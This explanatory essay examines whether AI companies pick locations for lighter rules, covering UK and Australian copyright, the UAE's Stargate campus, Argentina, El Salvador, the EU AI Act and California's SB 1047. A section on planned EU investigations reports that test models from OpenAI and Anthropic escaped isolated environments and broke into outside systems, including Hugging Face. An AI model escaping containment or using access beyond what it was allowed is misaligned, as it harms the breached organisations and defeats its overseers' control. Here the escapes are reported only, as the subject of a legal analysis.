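There seems to be no public evidence that any developer chose the country for a particular training run because of its copyright law. In its statement, Stability said where it trains but didn't explain why. Onward argues that British copyright law pushes developers towards the United States, Japan and Singapore, and notes that no prominent language model is trained in the UK. But companies would probably also train elsewhere if they wanted cheaper electricity or more chips.

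British officials are more cautious than Onward. They report that the UK's share of the world's "notable" AI models fell from about 11 per cent in 2010–14 to 3 per cent in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. They think copyright is probably a barrier to frontier training in the UK, but that computing capacity and energy costs may also explain the decline. Copyright law did not become stricter over this period, so it can hardly explain the fall by itself, but it may have become a bigger obstacle as developers began to need billions of documents instead of small, specialised datasets.

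A survey the officials cite also suggests that regulation is a secondary reason to leave. About one in three British AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. More than 25 per cent gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, while just over 10 per cent gave the regulatory environment, which covers much more than copyright.

Data is currently a small part of the cost of AI as well. The government estimates that revenue from training datasets was equal to about 1 per cent of global AI investment in 2024. But this may understate the importance of copyright, because developers paid nothing for most of the material they copied. If they had to license all of it, their data costs could be much higher, and so could the benefit of training in a country without that requirement.

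The evidence suggests that copyright law rules out some countries but does not determine which of the others a company chooses. Large developers avoid training in the UK, where they would need licences, but usually train in the United States even though Singapore's law is clearer and more permissive.

Australia is the best recent example of a country where a developer says it has ruled out training models under current copyright law. The government rejected a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said the law would have to change before it considered training models there, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly called copyright the "gating problem" for local training.

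That is more specific than OpenAI's submission to the UK, but it is still part of a negotiation. OpenAI has said that it won't discuss training in Australia unless the law changes, but not that it would train there if the law did change. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their size to pressure governments and offered to negotiate a price for licences instead, according to ACS's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*.

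The pressure may be working. Leaked slides showed that Australian officials had been testing two schemes that would let companies train on works whose owners had not opted out. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister denied OpenAI had issued an ultimatum. If Australia adopts either scheme, OpenAI's decision on whether to train there will be better evidence of how much copyright matters than any submission has been.

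OpenAI and Anthropic are already investing in Australian data centres under existing law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training* reports that OpenAI has agreed to take capacity at a planned site in Sydney and that Anthropic is a partner in one in Queensland. A company can run a finished model for customers without storing the works it was trained on in the same data centre, so a country can still attract data centres even if its strict copyright law keeps training out.

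## Countries that court AI data centres: the UAE, Argentina and El Salvador

The United Arab Emirates, Argentina and El Salvador have presented themselves as places where the government won't hinder AI companies. Of the three, only the UAE is known to have a very large AI data centre under construction. The UAE also offered plentiful electricity, state money and a deal with Washington over chips, so light regulation doesn't fully explain why the data centre is being built there. Australia has also attracted AI data centres, while keeping a copyright law that OpenAI wants changed.

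### Where the world's AI chips are

Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 clusters of AI chips, using a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The United States has 77.6 per cent of their combined computing power, China has 10.8 per cent, and all other countries together have 11.6 per cent. The map covers only clusters whose location and performance are known. China's real share may be higher, since Chinese companies have reason not to disclose chips they obtained despite American export controls, but a few missing sites would not close the gap with the United States.

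Epoch AI also counts chips by owner. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A country can therefore host many chips but control few of them. For example, the chips in an Amazon data centre in Bahrain count as American by this measure.

A government that wants a frontier-scale data centre also usually needs the United States to license the chip exports, even if it has few rules of its own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all of the computing power behind leading AI models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan. Most of the chip designs are American, and Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

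### Training a model and serving its users

When a developer trains a large model, many thousands of chips work on one computation and constantly exchange results, which they do best when close together. The developer can then copy the finished model to other data centres, where separate groups of chips run it independently to answer users' questions, a stage called inference.

A hypothetical developer trains a model in Ohio and then rents 50 megawatts of capacity in a Gulf state to serve customers there. The Gulf state gets construction work, a buyer for its electricity and faster answers for local users. The researchers and the decisions about what the model can do stay in Ohio. If the Gulf site shut down, the developer could send its customers' questions to another country, perhaps with a slight delay.

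A country doesn't need its own data centre to use a model. Millions of Argentinians use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025), though nobody has yet built the data centre that OpenAI hopes to use there.

A new data centre is weak evidence that frontier AI has moved, because most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. The compute used to train leading models is even more concentrated than the chips. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch's data up to August 2026, shows that models associated with the United States and China account for nearly all of it. But the chart tracks the countries associated with each model, so it might miss a training run that an American company carried out in Abu Dhabi.

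### What the UAE is building

The UAE-US AI Campus and its first phase, Stargate UAE, are often called by the same name. The campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, originally on one site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

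Construction of Stargate UAE, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna, G42's data centre company, said in Khaleej Times's *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that two 100-megawatt buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the announcement and that workers were installing equipment inside. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this part as almost finished. But in late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it had not yet opened and called the progress unclear. Stargate UAE then had no publicly confirmed working capacity, and the other 4 gigawatts of the campus were still only planned.

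The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE will cost about $30 billion. Cabral (2026) reports in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that the cost has risen 50 per cent above the original forecast in less than a year. The project is very large for a country of about 11 million people, but OpenAI has bigger ones. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus, ten times the planned size of Stargate UAE, from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

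The partners have mostly described Stargate UAE as a way to serve users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI has also been signing up local customers. In November 2026 it agreed with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plans do not prevent OpenAI from training models in Abu Dhabi, but the company has not said it will move its frontier training there.

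### Chips in exchange for conditions

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration wrote a rule that would have capped the UAE's imports of advanced AI chips. Trump's administration withdrew it in May and reached a preliminary deal that could let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Biden rule would have allowed a third or a quarter as much computing power. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reports that about 100,000 of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

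The research firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts can power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, and the full gigawatt about 500,000 chips. One year's imports under the deal would therefore fill Stargate UAE, if Washington issued the licences.

The United States was slow to approve chip exports for Stargate UAE. G42 was already building the data centre in October 2025, while the American export rules for its chips were still undefined, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The next month, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. By TrendForce's figures, that is enough for about 68 megawatts, or about a third of the data centre's first 200 megawatts. American companies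 operating in the UAE need separate licences.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Opponents of the deal in Washington feared that Chinese companies would still get the chips, or rent them through a cloud service. Supporters replied that if the United States refused the deal, the Gulf states would turn to China.

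These conditions make Abu Dhabi a poor place to escape American control. The UAE's AI rules are light, but a company that puts chips there is still subject to American export licences, which Washington can tighten or stop granting. As in Singapore, the lighter local rules would do little for an American developer.

### Electricity and the state

The Emirati government's control over the country's power system has probably mattered more to developers than its AI rules. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, and a new AI campus may wait for years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

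The UAE still has to build the power supply for its planned data centres. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used only 3. Running all year at its full 1 gigawatt, Stargate UAE alone could use 8.8 terawatt-hours, almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres. The full campus could use 44 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. State companies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, that would supply 1 gigawatt day and night. Together they would roughly meet the needs of the campus's first 2 gigawatts.

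This arrangement is quick but not deregulated. According to The National, the UAE doesn't let companies contract directly with wind or solar farms, and the state buys renewable power only through utility auctions. A technology company that has promised to run on clean energy may find this more restrictive than the rules in Texas. The UAE offers a government that can make decisions quickly and fund them, which is nearly the opposite of the small state that Milei promises in Argentina.

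### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its supposed location, which two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.

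Khazna says its existing data centres kept running throughout and that the war did not delay deliveries to the campus, partly because it already had hundreds of pieces of equipment in storage there. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, who had been asking whether it was still building, but the buildings it described in August suggest the work continued.

The war seems to have changed plans for the other 4 gigawatts. Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were revising the design, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and blast-resistant concrete, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Nobody has published a new cost, but each extra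 site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

Spreading out the campus would make it less useful for training, because it is harder to use five 1-gigawatt sites for a single training run than one 5-gigawatt site. The five sites can still serve about as many users. If the UAE goes ahead, its system for serving customers will be better protected, but the country will be less attractive to companies that want to train the largest models.

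Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed. One cause of this risk is that Iran is targeting sites linked to the United States, and the UAE can do little about that because it needs American chips and partners.

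### Milei's offer to AI companies

Argentina has made lack of regulation its main selling point. In June 2024 Demian Reidel, who was then chief economic adviser to President Javier Milei, told the Financial Times that investing there would give technology companies a "hedge" against new rules in the United States and Europe. He and Milei had just met the heads of OpenAI and Apple in California. PYMNTS's *Argentina Woos AI Giants as World Steps Up Regulations* summarises the interview, in which Reidel also said Argentina could become the world's fourth AI hub.

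Folha de S.Paulo's *Javier Milei quer fazer da Argentina um polo de IA* (2024) reports that Ignacio Labaqui, an analyst in Buenos Aires, thought companies would want Argentina to end its strict controls on moving money out of the country and make lasting economic reforms before investing. Annual inflation was then 289 per cent. A developer can't easily pay for billions of dollars of imported chips, or send profits home, if the government restricts access to foreign currency.

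Milei has since made the offer more specific. In an article described in ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026), he promised to keep AI unregulated, tax the industry lightly and create "non-human corporations", limited-liability companies that AI agents or robots would run. He wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail. In September he told the United Nations that Argentina would not regulate AI pre-emptively (Bubola and Politi, *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*).

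The promise helped attract at least one rich supporter, Peter Thiel, an early backer of seasteading, who moved to Argentina with his family in 2026. ABC Color cites a New York Times report that he moved partly because he was worried about the direction of the United States, particularly a proposed Californian tax on billionaires. The move was personal and did not bring a data centre to Argentina.

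### The investment law and its bigger successor

In June 2024, Milei's government persuaded Congress to pass an investment law known by its Spanish initials, RIGI. It gives projects worth more than $200 million special tax, customs and currency terms for 30 years, according to Digital Journal's *Can an ambitious Milei make Argentina an AI giant?*. The currency terms address one of Labaqui's objections, at least for large investors.

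A second bill, the "Súper RIGI", would cut income tax for projects of at least $1 billion in new industries, including AI data centres, from 25 per cent under the existing scheme to 15 per cent. Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* also reports that the bill would bar the state for 30 years from applying changes in tax, currency, economic or environmental law that hurt a project's profits, and would let foreign tribunals settle disputes. Honduras Próspera relied on similar promises, and its arbitration shows that an investor may receive compensation even if the original rules do not stay in force.

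The lower house passed the bill in mid-2026, but it stalled in the Senate. To win votes, Milei's allies added requirements. According to El Destape's *La Libertad Avanza maquilló el dictamen del Súper RIGI*, companies would have to offer a fifth of the investment to local suppliers if those suppliers were competitive on price and quality, and projects that use a lot of power, such as data centres, would have to account for their connection to the grid. Senators changed the text, so the lower house must vote again. Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026) reports that the government put the bill on the agenda of a special session running through December.

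The original RIGI has attracted money mostly for energy and mining, not for AI. By 2 December 2026 the government had approved 32 projects worth $132 billion, of which companies had spent $9.1 billion, according to Perfil's *RIGI* (2026). Companies that want Argentina's shale gas or copper have to go there, so better terms can persuade them to start digging, but a company that wants a data centre can compare Patagonia with dozens of other places.

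### A letter of intent and no building site

Two weeks before the legislative elections of October 2025, President Javier Milei's office announced Stargate Argentina, a 500-megawatt data centre costing up to $25 billion. The announcement was based on a letter of intent between OpenAI and Sur Energy, a small Argentine developer, to "explore" a project. Sur Energy would find the site, partners and investors, and OpenAI welcomed the "potential opportunity" to buy computing capacity from the project. *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) reports that OpenAI didn't plan to invest its own money.

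Emiliano Kargieman, Sur Energy's co-founder, hoped to start building in 2026 and open in early 2027, and said the investment would be impossible without the RIGI. Seven months later, Perfil's *Sin rastros de Stargate, el proyecto que anunció Presidencia* (2026) reported that 17 investments had been approved under that law and another 23 were under review, but Stargate was in neither group. In September there was still little sign that anyone had chosen a site, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia*.

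Other developers have plans too.

| Project | Planned capacity | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina (Sur Energy, OpenAI) | 500 MW | Letter of intent |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | up to 500 MW | Power supplier seeking a data centre developer |
| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW, perhaps 3,000 MW later | Land leased, no customer, construction from about 2028 |
| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW | Under study |

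La Opinión's *La Argentina en la carrera global por los centros de datos* found that none of these projects had reached construction. Companies have still shown interest, and visitor logs that the Associated Press obtained show representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle meeting Milei or his aides. Patagonia has cold air for cooling, strong winds, one of the world's largest shale deposits and few residents who would be disturbed by noise. But according to La Opinión, the region lacks enough power lines and the backup fibre-optic connections that a large data centre needs.

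Developers mainly cite these physical advantages when they explain their interest. Marta Zlotkowska of Green Capital, a Polish energy company, told the Associated Press, in *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, that people in crowded parts of the United States and Europe were fighting over access to the grid. Regulation also matters, since permits and local opposition slow construction in those places, but the rules involved concern land and electricity. A country that lacks power lines can't make up for them by promising not to regulate AI.

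Milei's approach may even be delaying some investors. A senior Argentine official told the Associated Press that companies were waiting for the country to settle its rules on training AI with copyrighted works and on sending personal data abroad. Declining to pass an AI law leaves existing copyright and privacy laws in force. Singapore's written copyright exception is more useful to a company that wants to train models than a promise not to pass an AI law.

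Investors also doubt that the promise will last. Milei faces an election in 2027, so a data centre that opens in 2028 could operate entirely under a different government. The opposition has already stalled the bill for non-human corporations and forced him to gut another that would have eased limits on foreign ownership of land.

### El Salvador's protection for developers

In early 2025, El Salvador's legislature passed a law to promote AI. The law set up a national AI agency and protects developers from liability when other people misuse their systems, a protection that Argentina has not written into law.

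El Salvador has about six million people, so its law covers only a small part of any global developer's risk. Suppose a company publishes a chatbot that anyone can download, and a fraudster uses it to write convincing messages that claim to be from a bank. A Salvadoran victim could sue the fraudster but would have trouble suing the developer. A victim in Spain would normally rely on Spanish or European law, and a victim in Florida on American law. Registering in San Salvador would not protect the company from those claims.

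Companies came to El Salvador mostly for customers or cryptocurrency business. Google opened an office in San Salvador in 2024 after agreeing to supply the government with cloud services. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked cryptocurrency, announced in January 2025 that it would move its headquarters to El Salvador. Both decisions came before the law passed. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to provide its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 public schools, giving it a million potential young users. xAI trains Grok in Tennessee and didn't need to move anything to El Salvador to serve them.

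No frontier developer is known to train its models in El Salvador, and the electricity supply would make it difficult. A data centre the size of Stargate UAE would use more power than the whole country does now. El Salvador could still host smaller AI companies that worry about lawsuits and need few chips. But their legal protection depends heavily on one party, because President Nayib Bukele's allies hold nearly all the seats in the legislature. They passed the law quickly and could change it just as fast.

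### The three offers compared

| | UAE | Argentina | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules | Mostly guidance, with American conditions on chips | Promise not to regulate; copyright and data rules unsettled | Law protecting developers from liability for misuse by others |
| Power | State builds supply and data centres together | Plentiful gas and wind, too few power lines | Small national grid |
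| Capital | State-backed companies and funds | Developers still looking for investors and customers | No large AI data centre project known |
| Chips | American licences, granted in stages | No large order known | No large order known |
| Security | Iranian strikes and threats | Far from the war, but policy may change after 2027 | No similar military threat, but law depends on one party |

El Salvador has the most explicit legal protection for developers and Argentina has made the most sweeping promise, yet neither is known to have a frontier-scale data centre under construction. Light rules alone have therefore not been enough to attract one, though they may still help. The UAE also has light AI rules, but the three countries differ in wealth, energy and alliances, so comparing them can't show how much the rules contributed. Argentina's offer is also fairly recent, and large power projects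 take years.

Although the war made Abu Dhabi less safe than Patagonia in March 2026, G42 kept building in the emirate, and OpenAI signed new agreements there in November. This suggests that safety is not investors' only concern. Once a company has spent billions on a site with power and licensed chips, starting again elsewhere may not be worthwhile, even after missile attacks.

### Do countries with lighter rules have larger AI industries?

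A pattern might be easier to see across more countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union as they stood on 30 July 2026. It checks them for four kinds of rule on general-purpose AI: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

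Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. South Africa had no relevant provisions, and Chile and Nigeria had only proposals. The UAE had no provisions on reporting serious incidents and no binding duty to assess large-scale risks. Argentina and El Salvador were not in the sample.

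Schwab and colleagues chose only countries without a frontier developer, which they defined as a company that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their sample can't show whether light rules help attract frontier developers, because it has no countries with one for comparison.

The two countries that come closest, France and Canada, don't suggest a simple relationship between regulation and where AI is built. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both build general-purpose models below the threshold. France is subject to the EU's AI Act, the strictest regime in the study, while Canada relies mostly on guidance. Outside the sample, China has frontier developers despite its mandatory security assessments.

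One could also use the mapping to compare each country's rules with the size of its AI industry, measured by investment or data centre capacity. Even a clear correlation would not show that the rules affected the industry's size, because rich countries tend to have both more regulators and more data centres. The following invented figures show how misleading the comparison could be.

| | Countries | Average data centre capacity |
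|---|---|---|
| Rich, strict rules | 6 | 80 MW |
| Rich, light rules | 2 | 100 MW |
| Poor, strict rules | 2 | 5 MW |
| Poor, light rules | 6 | 10 MW |

Among both rich and poor countries, those with lighter rules have more data centre capacity. But the eight strict countries average 61 megawatts and the eight lenient ones 33, because most of the strict countries are rich. Comparing only these averages would make it seem that regulation attracts data centres.

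The causation could also run the other way. A government with a large AI industry has more reason to write rules for it, and a large industry has more money to lobby against them. The number of provisions is also a poor measure of strictness. Schwab and colleagues warn that it shows how much governments have written, not how strong the duties are, and they did not study enforcement.

A more informative test would follow one country through a change in its AI rules while its power supply, taxes and access to chips stayed the same. Argentina won't provide that test even if Congress passes the Súper RIGI, because the bill would change taxes, customs and currency rules together, and the country has no general AI law to repeal.

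## Threats to leave Europe and California over AI laws

The European Union and California both passed laws on frontier AI after companies had warned about leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU, but took it back two days later. In August 2024 OpenAI and several investors predicted that a California safety bill would drive companies out of the state. The governor vetoed it and signed a narrower one a year later. No frontier developer is known to have left either place because of these laws, though some have kept products out of Europe.

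### Altman's remark and what OpenAI did next

Altman spoke to reporters on 24 May 2023 at University College London, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. The draft might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have added safety requirements. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. He supported some regulation, and a week earlier had asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.

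Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply, a milder remark than the headlines suggested. But DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that he also told Reuters the draft was "overregulating" and that he had heard it would "get pulled back". European politicians took his remark as a bargaining move. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting "blackmail".

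On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave Europe. The Decoder (2023) commented that the company had never meant to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. The EU has about 450 million people, but the argument holds with the lower figure.

OpenAI then expanded in Europe. In September 2023 it announced an office in Dublin, and it later made an Irish subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT to users in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

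Altman also got much of what he wanted. The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not treat a model as high risk merely because people can use it for many purposes. A separate chapter on general-purpose models requires most developers to provide documentation and places further duties on developers of the most capable models. The threat's effect is hard to judge, because OpenAI had already been arguing that its models were not inherently high risk, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter treatment of general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers.

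### What leaving Europe would cost

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, so closing a European office does not exempt a company that keeps selling there. The Act also covers some foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU directly. If a firm in Texas uses AI to rank job applicants and a Dutch employer uses the rankings, the Act can apply even though the software runs only in Texas.

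The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

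Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion, including €8 billion from the EU. Its maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. If it keeps 30 per cent of its EU revenue after paying to serve customers there, leaving would cost it €2.4 billion a year, twice the maximum fine. Leaving would make financial sense only if compliance were extremely expensive.

For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the higher limit on fines is €15 million. A start-up with €50 million in sales could in theory owe 30 per cent of them, which gives it more reason to avoid Europe. But the heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and few start-ups train models that large.

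### Keeping one product out of Europe

A company that dislikes a European rule has options short of leaving.

| What the company does | Does EU law still apply? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Closes its European offices but keeps selling there | Yes | Local staff and contacts |
| Keeps one model out of the EU | Yes, for everything else it offers there | European business from that model |
| Stops offering anything in the EU | Mostly not | The whole market |

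In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the multimodal versions excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with those models, and European developers could download the text-only versions.

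Meta's main complaint was about the EU's privacy regulation, not the AI Act. It wanted to train models on posts by European users and said it could not get clear answers from privacy regulators about whether that was legal. Yet it planned to release the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law is almost the same. This suggests Meta was reacting more to how regulators applied the law than to the law itself.

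Meta also lost little by withholding Llama. It gives the models away, so it lost no sales by excluding European developers, and it kept running Facebook and Instagram for hundreds of millions of Europeans. A threat to withhold a free model is therefore easier to believe than a threat to withdraw a paid one. OpenAI, for example, sells subscriptions and would lose revenue every month it kept a model out of Europe. It launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU and the UK, but added both within three months.

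Leaving a country and withholding a model from it also harm different people. If a developer leaves, the country loses jobs and tax revenue. If the developer withholds a model, local researchers and start-ups have to use an older or weaker one, even though nobody has moved and investment figures haven't changed.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents. A configuration error at Irregular, a company that tests Anthropic's models, had given Claude real internet access, and Claude had got into the systems of three organisations.

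The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though this could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

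The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it cannot cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

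The official's reading makes sense as policy but goes further than the Act's text. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and it has no exception for models that escape. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test falls into that category once the model reaches the internet. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these models reached the internet by accident.

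Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the article refers to risks "at Union level", and Hugging Face is a New York company with French founders and a Paris office. This may be why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

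The exemption would not cover a company's test of a model it already sold in Europe. If the model was unreleased, a court may have to decide whether the exemption or Article 55 applies.

The result matters for companies choosing where to do research. If the Commission wins, any developer that wants to sell in Europe may have to meet European standards in its tests, even in a laboratory in San Francisco or Singapore. If the companies win, the Act will cover little of what happens before release, so a developer could avoid European testing rules without moving its research.

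American companies can also resist by asking their own government for help, which would cost them less than leaving. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to increase the tension. Pressure from Washington could weaken enforcement while OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling to Europeans.

### The fight over SB 1047

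Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. According to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger would either save* (Brice, 2024), companies whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for severe risks, limit the risks they found, and be able to shut a model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and they would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

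Much of the industry said the bill would make California a worse place to build AI. Google warned that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 140 founders wrote that California might not "remain the location of choice for AI companies", in a letter quoted by Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment.

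NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, reminded legislators in August that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised money since 2020. Very few could have spent $100 million training one model, so the bill would have placed no direct duty on most of them. Transformer points out that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which both presented themselves as defenders of small companies, owned stakes in OpenAI. Start-ups that build on someone else's large model could still have suffered if the bill had delayed that model or made it more expensive.

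In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere "in search of greater opportunity", but it did not say that it would leave. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models instead, mainly because the risks concerned national security. A company could not have avoided a federal law by moving to another state.

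Wiener dismissed the prediction that companies would flee as a "tired argument", replying that the bill would bind anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever they had their headquarters. This answers the first half of Lofgren's warning, since a developer that reincorporated in Nevada would have had the same duties as before. It doesn't answer the second half, because a developer could have escaped the bill by refusing to serve California, though it would have lost a market of 39 million people and many of the technology companies that buy the most AI.

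OpenAI's prediction about engineers is also hard to follow. The bill placed duties on developers, not on their staff, so an engineer would not have escaped any of its requirements by moving to Austin to work for a company that still served Californians. Investors had a more plausible concern. If compliance and lawsuits made frontier models less profitable, investors might put less money into AI companies wherever those companies were based. That would reduce AI development overall, which is a serious objection to a bad law, but it would not move development to Texas or abroad.

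NVCA (2024) told the governor in September that the bill would push investment to rival hubs "both inside and outside the U.S." and cost the state revenue. A company that moved abroad would still have had to comply with the bill if it wanted customers in California.

The industry was divided over the bill. Wiener amended it in August, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping a proposed regulatory agency. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it still worried about broad enforcement and reporting duties. A company has more trouble arguing that compliance is impossible when a rival frontier developer finds the bill acceptable. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while eight members of Congress urged a veto and Nancy Pelosi separately opposed it.

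### The veto, and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public false confidence about smaller models. He also stressed how many leading AI companies are based in California. Warnings that companies would leave may have influenced him, but the message does not show that they were decisive.

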